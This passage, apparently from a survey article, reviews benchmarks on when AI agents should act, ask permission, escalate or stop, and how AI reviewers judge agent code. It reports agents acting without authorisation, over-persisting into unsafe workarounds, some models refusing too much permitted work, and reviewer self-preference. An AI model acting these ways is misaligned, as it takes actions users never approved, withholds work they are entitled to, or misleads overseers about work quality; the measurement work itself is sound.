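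The other failures were more common. In 19.7% of the runs the agent acted without objecting, and in 17.8% it held back but never clearly declined or asked. The second failure does no direct harm, but the user may not realise that the work has not been done.

An agent could avoid some of these errors by doing all its lookups before its first irreversible action. In the flight example, this would require one extra search. It wouldn't help in the many cases where the agent has already received the warning but goes ahead.

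### When the agent lacks permission

A request can be clear and feasible without authorising a particular action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates four responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse for some other reason such as harm. Liu and colleagues count the last three together as abstention. Each of the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench* has an instruction, context and a proposed action. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the bin, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently may need approval.

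Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently, and the majority label served as the reference answer. At least two students agreed on 149 scenarios, labelling 69 "act", 71 "ask for permission", 8 "request a fact" and 1 "refuse". The scores therefore mainly reflect how well agents choose between acting and asking for permission. The students themselves often disagreed about whether the agent should act. Krippendorff's alpha for acting versus any other response was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

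Pochampally showed each scenario five times to each of ten models. The last two columns show how often each kind of error occurred, as a share of the scenarios in which it was possible.

| Model | Same response as the majority | Acted when the majority would not | Held back when the majority would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% |
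| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differed much more in how often they acted without permission than in how often they were needlessly cautious. The best model scored about as well as a person would, since each student agreed with the other two on 74–80% of scenarios.

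A high score doesn't show that a model responds to the right things. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases about missing information. It agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But 96 of the scenarios form 48 pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the user can undo the action. The rule changed its decision in only nine pairs (19%), while the models responded to the difference in between 46% and 71%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most often, didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs where one scenario had higher stakes.

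All ten models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had asked for something narrower than the action. Making the action irreversible reduced how often they acted by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65. These last two ranges are less reliable because 13 of the 24 pairs also differed in some other way.

Models were also more cautious when judging an action than when doing the work. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and gave the models a way to ask the user. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate falling from 47.5% to 4.2%. The tasks didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, so it isn't clear what caused the drop. Still, watching an agent work is a better way to learn how often it will ask than giving it a questionnaire.

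Models did much better when a written policy determined the right answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 97–100% balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. These cases were simpler than real work, but they suggest that developers who can say which actions need approval should write those rules down.

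### Continuing after the evidence is in

Coding agents have a related problem when something outside their control blocks the work. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 software repair tasks that agents could in principle solve and added one of twelve faults to each run. Some faults need outside help, some only prevent the agent from testing its work, and some disappear if the agent tries again. In another condition, the reported bug is already gone.

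For each lasting fault, a set of rules defines what the agent must observe, and which reasonable remedies it must try, before it has sufficient evidence. The first step that meets these conditions is $t^*$. For example, if the source folder is read-only, the agent must have had an edit fail and must also have either seen who owns the file or failed to change its permissions. An agent that gives up before $t^*$, or before retrying a temporary fault, has made a "premature handoff". An agent that keeps trying after $t^*$, when only outside help would work, is "over-persisting".

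Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. When the agents needed outside help, they had sufficient evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34.0% of runs continued until they reached the limit. The agents could already have ended the run and marked the result as unverified.

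Half of the runs gave the agent a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions to use it for lasting faults it couldn't fix. This cut the share of runs that reached the limit to 6.7% and the average number of calls after $t^*$ to 17.5. All the unsafe workarounds that Chen and colleagues detected came after $t^*$, and the share of runs with such a workaround fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. Because the agent received the tool and the instructions together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

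The tool's effect depended on the model. Kimi K2.5 reached the limit 73.3 percentage points less often with it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra had never reached the limit, but they stopped sooner after $t^*$. The smaller Qwen3-Coder escalated in only 19.7% of the runs that needed escalation. The tool also caused a few premature handoffs. In ten runs, nine of them by Terra, the agent escalated without having written any code, although the fault cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

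Chen and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen3-Coder a program that tracks errors and failed remedies and reminds the agent to review its remaining options. On 102 new tasks, the escalation rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. In this test, escalating removed the fault, and the agent then solved 21.8% of the blocked tasks, up from 7.6%. Its success on unblocked tasks hardly changed. So the model could often use the evidence once the program had assembled it.

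An escalation's usefulness also depends on whether its message gives a person enough information to act. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, rated 74.1% of the messages from the main experiment as sufficient. Nearly all of them named the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already done or tested.

### Asking only the questions that matter

Agents that can ask for help don't necessarily ask for the information they need. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents with full information solve 80–90% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they lack some details but can ask a person, the best solve only about 30%.

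Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, try to select questions whose answers would change the program, in line with the value-of-information rule. Their method first generates many possible questions and removes those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers, A and B, and has a model write three programs under each. It then runs all six programs on at least seven shared inputs. If $o_A(x)$ is the output that at least two of the three A programs give for input $x$, and $o_B(x)$ is the same for B, the method keeps the question only if

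$$o_A(x)\neq o_B(x)\quad\text{for some input } x.$$

Requiring two programs to agree reduces the chance that a single coding error looks like a difference in meaning. The agent then asks up to five of the remaining questions, one at a time, and drops any that earlier answers have settled.

Fang and colleagues compared the questions agents asked about 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming requests with a reference list. The method's average F1 score with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 41.20%, 13.88 points above the best alternative. F1 combines the share of the agents' questions that were on the list, which was 45.42%, with the share of the list that the agents asked about. That second share was only 38.01%, so the agents still missed most of the listed questions. The scores also depend on how well GPT-4o matched the agents' questions to the list.

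Running the programs accounted for only part of the gain. With GPT-5-mini, F1 fell from 35.36% to 32.58% without that step, and to 26.69% without the step that chooses each question based on earlier answers.

Better questions improved the programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 64.02% under the best alternative to 64.63%, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro from 56.10% to 57.32%. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the listed questions, yet 62.50% of its programs passed, probably because it guessed many of the missing details correctly. Trinh and colleagues report a much larger gap, which suggests that asking matters most when an agent can't work out the missing details from context.

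If an agent doesn't ask beforehand, a person can still review its choices afterwards. Fang and colleagues built an add-on for the coding tool Claude Code that lists decisions the agent made that the request left open. Over 40 tasks, it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account. In one demonstration, a user asked for support for the compression format Brotli, and the add-on showed that the agent had also enabled another format, so the user could decide whether that was acceptable.

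### How test design affects the scores

These tests can identify kinds of warning that an agent misses, but they don't measure how often it will miss them at work. Half of Liu and colleagues' tasks call for abstention, whereas most everyday requests probably don't. If only one request in 50 called for it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rates would mean that it wrongly went ahead on about 0.7% of all requests and mishandled about 9.3% of all requests when it should have carried them out. A company might then care more about the mishandled requests.

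Flawed tasks probably explain few of the failures. Three people checked 100 of the model-written pairs, and each judged 94–98% of them well designed. Running each task only once is a bigger limitation. When Pochampally repeated each scenario five times, some models gave the same answer every time in only 53% of scenarios. Averages over 263 pairs vary less, but small differences between models, such as the 0.1 points between the top two, are not meaningful.

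The orchestration code around the model, often called a harness, also affects performance. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models three times each in five harnesses, on human-written tasks for 35 simulated services. On tasks where some of the information was available only from the user, a harness called OpenHands raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 10.3 points compared with a simple loop, but lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. In 29.5% of attempts at these tasks, the agent finished without consulting the user. Human reviewers agreed with the model judges in 92–100% of the cases they checked, so judging errors are unlikely to explain this rate. However, the task writers kept only tasks that a strong model had failed without help, so the rate is probably higher than in ordinary use.

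In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) made their test more realistic by taking real coding sessions and having a model continue them as the user. A judge found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions and more realistic than scenarios a model wrote from scratch. About seven in ten of the 900 continuations with Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no overreach. Overreach varied more by situation than by model, but Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat a question about the code as an instruction to change it.

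### Models released since

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, many of them newer, on 60 pairs in which the same request is possible in one environment and impossible in the other. GPT-6 Astra passed 70.0% of the pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol 66.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 48.3% each, and Claude Opus 5 38.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Liu and colleagues' test with 59.5%, passed only 35.0% of the pairs in *HERA*, so scores from the two tests aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra passed twice as many *HERA* pairs as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only two more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

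Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to abstain when appropriate raised its correct abstentions from 61.7% to 68.3% but lowered its completion of possible tasks from 68.3% to 63.3%. Luo and colleagues got better results by repeatedly revising the harness in response to failures. Before an important action, the revised harness checks whether sources agree and whether the agent has met all the constraints. It raised Luna's correct abstentions to 83.3% and its completion of possible tasks to 76.7%, and raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 70.0% to 80.0% of pairs. It typically doubled the cost in the 14 models for which they analysed costs.

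Some newer models hold back too much. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 300 pairs of cases in which a rule allows an action in one case and prohibits it in the other. In one pair, an agent has to pay $42,800, and the approver's limit is $50,000 in one case and $30,000 in the other. With all the facts available, GPT-6 Luna took only 3.0% of the prohibited actions but completed only 51.0% of the permitted ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 took 5.3% and completed 57.0%. Both are small, fast models, so larger ones may do better. When Zhang and colleagues hid facts that the rule depended on, GPT-6 Luna took the prohibited action at least once in 21.0% of the pairs. This fell to 3.0% when it could look the facts up with a separate tool.

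The newest models also don't always stop when they are allowed to. In one case from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, all 13 agents reported that a check had failed but continued. When the instructions explicitly allowed them to stop, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped.

Newer agents also tend to ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer for simulated users, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of the information tasks. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated. It is hard to tell from this test how much agents would gain from asking better questions, because 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task.

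## How does an agent judge whether work is good enough?

When an agent submits work, the reviewer needs criteria and evidence about whether the work meets them. The reviewer then gives a verdict and, if the work goes back to its author, feedback on what to change.

### From criteria to feedback

In the discount-code example, the bug report supplies one criterion, that an empty basket must not crash the shop. The reviewing agent rejected the first fix under an unwritten one, that customers should get the discount they entered. Reviewers often have to work out such criteria for themselves. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a code reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The automated checks that grade a model's code during training can use extra information about the task, without relying on a guess about what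 the developer wanted. A reviewer in everyday use gets ambiguous code and an incomplete specification, and many of its false alarms come from misreading the developer's intentions.

An agent can judge work using tests, formal checks or a model's reading of the work. Suppose a shop's program crashes when a customer enters a discount code for an empty basket, and a bad fix stops the crash by throwing the discount away. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, but it covers only those inputs. The bad fix would pass a test that enters a code for an empty basket and looks for a crash. A formal check proves that a program has a stated property for every input, but the property may be the wrong one. The bad fix would also pass a check that the program never crashes. A model that reads the change can detect the lost discount, but it can also miss it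 or flag something harmless.

A reviewer does better with several kinds of evidence. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. A reviewer that can run code can also check whether a suspected problem is real. In an online shop, for example, it can add a shirt to the basket and look at the total.

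As with the decision to go ahead, the right verdict depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. If accepting unsound work causes a loss of $L$ and sending back sound work causes a loss of $R$, a reviewer should accept work only when the probability that it is sound is at least $L/(L+R)$. If $L$ is 20 times $R$, the threshold is about 95%. The verdict takes effect only if the workflow authorizes the reviewer to accept work or send it back.

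A rejection is more useful to the author if it explains what is wrong. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, the multi-agent system built by Wang and colleagues, the reviewer also describes the problem, such as an input that a program doesn't handle or a doubtful step in a mathematical solution. The system passes on the artifact with this feedback so the author can repair it, then reviews the revision as a new artifact. In the bug fix, useful feedback would give the steps that reveal the problem (enter a code, then add a shirt), the result (the customer pays full price) and the correct result (the discount applies). The author can then check the repair before resubmitting it, which may avoid another round of review.

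### How much accepted work is unsound

A reviewer's error rates don't by themselves determine how much of the accepted work is unsound, because this also depends on the quality of the submissions. Suppose 80% of submissions are sound, and a reviewer passes 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, the reviewer passes 760 of the 800 sound ones and 60 of the 200 unsound ones. Of the 820 accepted, 60 are unsound, or 7.3%. In general, if a share $s$ of submissions is sound, and the reviewer passes a share $a$ of the sound ones and $b$ of the unsound ones, the unsound share of accepted work is

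$$\frac{(1-s)\,b}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}.$$

With a weaker author who gets only half of the submissions right, 24% of the work the same reviewer accepts would be unsound. With an author who gets 95% right, the figure would be 1.6%. A company that switches to a worse coding agent can therefore end up with many more bugs even if its reviewer is as good as before.

The reviewer in the first case also sends back 180 submissions, 40 of which (22%) are sound. Rejecting sound work wastes time and can also introduce errors. In the spreadsheet tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one because a reviewer had rejected it.

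Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates checks everything the first one passes, and work is accepted only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, 722 sound and 18 unsound submissions get through, so only 2.4% of the accepted work is unsound. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's judgements, the figure stays at 7.3%. The table also shows a case in between, where the two reviewers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 among sound submissions and among unsound ones.

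| Reviewers | Unsound share of accepted work | Share of sound work sent back |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| Two, independent | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Two, identical judgements | 7.3% | 5.0% |

If a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, an agent should accept work only when it is at least 95.2% likely to be sound. A pass from one reviewer makes it 92.7% likely. Two independent passes raise this to 97.6%, but two passes with a correlation of 0.5 raise it only to 95.0%, just below the threshold.

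### Shared errors and self-preference

An author and a reviewer that are both language models are unlikely to err independently, since they may have learned from similar data and may work from the same instructions. If the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the author, it will pass more of the author's unsound work. In the example above, raising that pass rate from 30% to 50% would raise the unsound share of accepted work from 7.3% to 11.6%.

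OpenAI's code reviewer provides some evidence on this question, because the same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code. Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5.1-Codex as a reviewer on problems that people had found in OpenAI's own code, and varied how much computation it could use. It consistently found more of the known problems in human-written code than in Codex's code. Its performance also fell faster on Codex's code when it had less computation.

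Shared blind spots could explain this pattern, but the bugs in Codex's code could also be harder for any reviewer to find. Testing an unrelated reviewer on the same bugs would help separate the two explanations. In everyday use the difference was smaller. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 53% of its comments on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. But these percentages don't count the bugs the reviewer missed, which are the main danger when a model checks its own work.

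*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would plant known bugs and security flaws in realistic pull requests, then compare reviewers that use the same model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one. If the independent reviewers found more of them, paying for a second model would be worthwhile.

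Self-preference is a different problem, in which a model rates work too highly because it comes from the same model or a similar one. A judge can have this bias and still agree closely with other judges. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which presents a system for generating research proposals, measured how much several model judges favoured systems from their own model family. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, had a negligible bias, lower than that of a Claude 4.8 model. But the Claude model agreed most closely with the judges' consensus, by a margin that wasn't statistically significant.

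Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest detecting self-preference in code review by hiding who wrote the code and changing its names, formatting or structure without changing what it does. If the verdict changes, the reviewer was responding to style. Hiding the author won't remove shared blind spots, because a reviewer that doesn't understand a bug will miss it whoever wrote the code. A second reviewer that runs the program is likely to help more than a second model that only reads the code.

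### Screening work with a cheaper model

Reviewing every artifact with a large model uses many tokens. Wang and colleagues measured three multi-agent frameworks, MetaGPT, AgentNet and LAS, on mathematics and programming problems. Review and routing (choosing which expert works next) used 31.7–43.5% of the large model's tokens. *Jev-LiteMAS* assigns routing and the first review to Jev, the lightweight decision model, so that a full language model re-reviews only the artifacts Jev flags.

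Let $\pi$ be the share of artifacts that need correction, $r$ the share of those that Jev flags, and $f$ the share of acceptable artifacts that Jev flags by mistake. The share that the full model has to review is

$$\rho=\pi r+(1-\pi)f,$$

and a share $\pi(1-r)$ of all artifacts consists of errors that Jev lets through. If 20% of artifacts need correction, and Jev flags 95% of those and 4% of the others, the full model reviews only 22% of the artifacts. The errors that Jev lets through make up 1%.

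Wang and colleagues compared *Jev-LiteMAS* with LAS on four benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5 as the large models. Jev-LiteMAS used 12.7–54.6% fewer large-model tokens and was faster in seven of the eight comparisons. Its accuracy differed from LAS's by −1.34 to +0.67 percentage points. The largest loss, on a programming benchmark, amounts to two problems out of 150, so it could easily be due to chance. The token counts exclude Jev's usage, but in the runs with GPT-5, Jev's fees were about 2% of GPT-5's.

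Much of this saving may come from using fewer tokens for routing. A separate comparison kept the Jev-based workflow and changed only the judge. When the work contained no planted errors, screening with Jev used 29.4% fewer tokens on mathematics and 24.2% fewer on programming than having the full model judge everything.

To test how well the screen catches mistakes, Wang and colleagues planted an error in the work of a randomly chosen expert. In an unprotected system, this cut accuracy from 96.67% to 46.67% on mathematics and from 86.00% to 39.33% on programming. The next table shows how often each kind of judge flagged planted errors and good work.

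| Judge | Flagged planted errors: mathematics | Flagged planted errors: programming | Flagged good work: mathematics | Flagged good work: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 95.33% | 91.33% | 4.00% | 6.67% |
| Full language model | 96.67% | 92.00% | 1.33% | 5.33% |
| Small language model (Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters) | 61.33% | 44.67% | 0.00% | 0.67% |

With Jev screening and re-review by the full model, final accuracy was 94.00% on mathematics and 84.67% on programming, about the same as when the full model judged everything. The small language model was the worst reviewer, even though it raised the fewest false alarms. It almost never flagged good work, but it missed more than a third of the planted errors in mathematics and more than half in programming.

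Planted errors may be easier to find than the ones models make by themselves, so these detection rates may be too high. Tests with planted errors also can't provide $\pi$, which has to come from records of ordinary work.

Unlike a second reviewer in series, the full model in the cascade never checks the work Jev passes. It can overrule Jev's flags but can't correct its false acceptances. Suppose both stages had the error rates from the base-rate example and erred independently. The full model would accept 38 of the 40 sound submissions that Jev had flagged, but also 42 of the 140 unsound ones. The unsound share of accepted work would rise from 7.3% to 11.3%. Screening is therefore safe only if the screen misses very few errors. A team could check this by sending a random sample of the passed artifacts to the full model.

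### AI review of AI-written code on GitHub

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 for the account names and standard phrases that identify coding agents. They found 2,830,284 pull requests written by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some pull requests in both groups. Four-fifths of the same-product cases were GitHub's Copilot reviewing its own pull requests. The practice grew from fewer than 100 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

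These figures don't show how often an AI review replaced a human one, because the records Selvanayagam and Ghaleb used cover only AI reviews, and a person may have reviewed many of the same changes. The records usually don't identify the underlying model, and two products may run the same one. The data also can't show whether the reviews were correct, because there are no known bugs to compare them against.

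Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left 58–65% more comments per pull request on their own changes than on other products' changes. At face value, this doesn't suggest that they review their own work more leniently. But the two groups of pull requests may differ in size, programming language and project, and a minority of pull requests with very many comments accounts for most of the gap.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined human review of agents' code in a sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen towards 14%, the usual share for human-written ones. However, the developer who had called the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.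 Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author.

Agents make pull requests easy to write, but someone still has to review them. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). The respondents didn't reject changes simply because an AI had written them. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose and came with evidence beyond the automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. When the explanation, the evidence or the owner is missing, the reviewer has to make up for it. Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt".

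The extra work can make reviews longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Newcomers may be worse off too. Another study they cite estimates that, with pressure from AI-generated contributions, the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been.

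An agent that writes code can reduce this burden by explaining its change and showing how it tested it. A reviewing agent can run further tests before a person looks at the code, but it can't take long-term responsibility for the code, and every mistaken comment it makes gives people something else to check.

### Why OpenAI's reviewer doesn't report every possible bug

Trębacz and colleagues tuned OpenAI's reviewer for precision, the share of its comments that are correct, and accepted somewhat lower recall, the share of real problems that it finds. They reason that developers will bypass a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms, and it then protects nobody. The aim is for each comment to maximise

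$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

The first term is the expected saving from a correct comment. The other two are the cost of checking the comment and the expected damage from a false alarm.

Suppose that an uncaught bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 10 lost minutes. A comment about the bug is worth making if it is at least 29% likely to be correct. If catching the problem would save only 12 minutes, the threshold rises to 91%. A reviewer should therefore mention a possible security hole on fairly weak evidence and leave out most remarks about style. Developers can use written instructions to set how much the reviewer reports, from only the most certain and critical problems to as many as possible.

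By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to comments were positive.

Precision is a sensible priority when the reviewer advises a person who remains responsible for the code. It is less sensible when the reviewer's approval is the last check before a merge, because a missed bug then goes straight into use. In the base-rate example, a reviewer tuned for precision might pass 99% of sound submissions and 50% of unsound ones, so 11.2% of accepted work would be unsound. A reviewer tuned for recall might pass 80% of sound submissions and 10% of unsound ones. That would cut the unsound share of accepted work to 3.0%, but a fifth of all sound work would be sent back.

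The checks OpenAI uses to grade code during training try to catch as many mistakes as possible, because false alarms matter less there. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review from the deployed reviewer as a guarantee of safety. A team that wants to merge on the reviewer's approval alone should first tune it for recall and measure how many known bugs it misses.

### Work that needs taste

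A failed test or a later crash can show that a reviewer misjudged code. Other work, such as a research plan, has no such check at the time of the decision. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can identify the AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts that each described a research problem. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and had scored them at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favored the same proposal 77% of the time. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, other researchers agreed with a preference only 53% of the time.

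The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, narrowly above chance. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which came out later. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. With 92 pairs, guessing usually scores between 40% and 60%, so the test can't reliably rank models whose scores fall in that range.

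Some of the failures came from applying the wrong criteria. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

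A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* didn't give enough resources for a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. The models judged each pair without any discussion. The labels also record preferences, so nobody knows whether the preferred projects would have produced better research. A model that disagrees with the researchers could in principle be right, but the large effect of the order suggests that much of the disagreement is error.

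Models look better at judging ideas in other tests. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Soundness was the only quality on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, and it was also the quality they agreed on least. However, Astra had also generated all of the ideas, and the correlation doesn't rule out self-preference, because scoring every idea one point too high would leave it unchanged.

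*IdeaScientist* reports a similar comparison for 50 proposals. Its two experts had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the three best model judges had correlations of 0.51–0.59 with the experts' average. This flatters the models slightly, because an average of two scores is less noisy than either score alone. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two as well as they agree with each other, that expert's correlation with their average would be

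$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{(1+0.56)/2}}\approx 0.63.$$

The models were therefore a little worse than another expert would probably have been, but the gap was much smaller than in *TASTE*. The choice of proposals may explain why. The ideas in the other two tests came from six and nine systems, some of which may have been clearly better than others. In *TASTE*, a single system wrote all the proposals, so the differences between them were probably subtler.

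Taste is easier to test when an experiment eventually produces a result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed AI research problem and let them choose a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

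An agent is therefore better able to review the design of an experiment than to decide whether its question is worth asking. Suppose a reviewer judges both sound and unsound work correctly 60% of the time. If 20% of submissions are unsound, 14.3% of the work it approves will still be unsound, and it will send back 40% of the sound work. Such a reviewer could help a person decide what to read first, but it would be a poor choice for deciding what to accept.

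## When should a cycle of review and revision end?

A reviewer that sends work back usually has to judge it again after the author revises it. If the cycle continues until the reviewer is satisfied, unsound work gets another chance to pass in every round, and a revision can also spoil work that was sound.

### Repeated chances to pass

Suppose a coding agent can't fix the discount-code bug, and the reviewer wrongly passes each of its attempts with a probability of 5%. If the rounds are independent, the chance that a bad fix passes within ten rounds is

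$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

The reviewer is equally accurate in every round, but the risk of accepting flawed work grows with each one because the workflow discards every rejection and acts on the first approval.

Scientists face the same problem when they test their data repeatedly. When there is no real effect, a researcher who tests for significance after every few participants and stops at the first significant result will still find one far more than 5% of the time. Cho and Sun (2026) make the same comparison in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* and prove that if the chance of a misleadingly good result never falls below some fixed level, a workflow that waits for such a result will eventually release its output on a task it can't do.

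Allowing more rounds of review can greatly increase the share of accepted work that is unsound. Suppose an author can't do a fifth of its tasks and produces sound drafts 90% of the time on the rest, and the reviewer passes 95% of sound drafts and 5% of unsound ones. After one round, 2.0% of the accepted work is unsound. If the author can submit up to ten independent drafts per task, the figure rises to 9.6%, because the tasks left after the first few rounds are mostly those the author can't do.

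Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models of that time retry short programming problems until an answer passed a limited set of tests, then used a larger set to find wrong answers that had passed. Even assuming free computing, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the harm from a wrong answer outweighed the benefit of a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

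The 40% figure assumes that the reviews are independent, but repeated reviews tend to share errors, as similar reviewers do. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. If a reviewer always misses the same 5% of an author's faulty submissions and catches the rest, showing it the same submission ten times is no riskier than showing it once. Revising between reviews can increase the risk, because the author fixes the faults that the reviewer points out and leaves the ones it overlooks. A bad draft may therefore become more likely to pass with each round.

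One simple correction is to divide the permitted error between the rounds. If the chance of a false pass is at most 0.5% in each of ten rounds, the chance of any false pass is at most 5%, whether or not the rounds are independent. Another is to require several passes in a row, as Macedo (2026) recommends in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*. With a 5% chance of a false pass per round, the chance of two consecutive false passes within ten independent rounds is 2.1%. Requiring consecutive passes helps much less if the reviewer misses the same fault every time.

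Iyengar shows that adding judges and taking a majority vote lowers the best achievable precision when the vote multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real model judges met this condition on the mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### When another revision is worth making

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, ask whether one more revision is likely to improve the work. Let $b$ be the probability that the current draft is sound, $\alpha$ the chance that a revision fixes an unsound draft, and $\beta$ the chance that it breaks a sound one. The expected change in the probability of soundness is

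$$(1-b)\alpha-b\beta,$$

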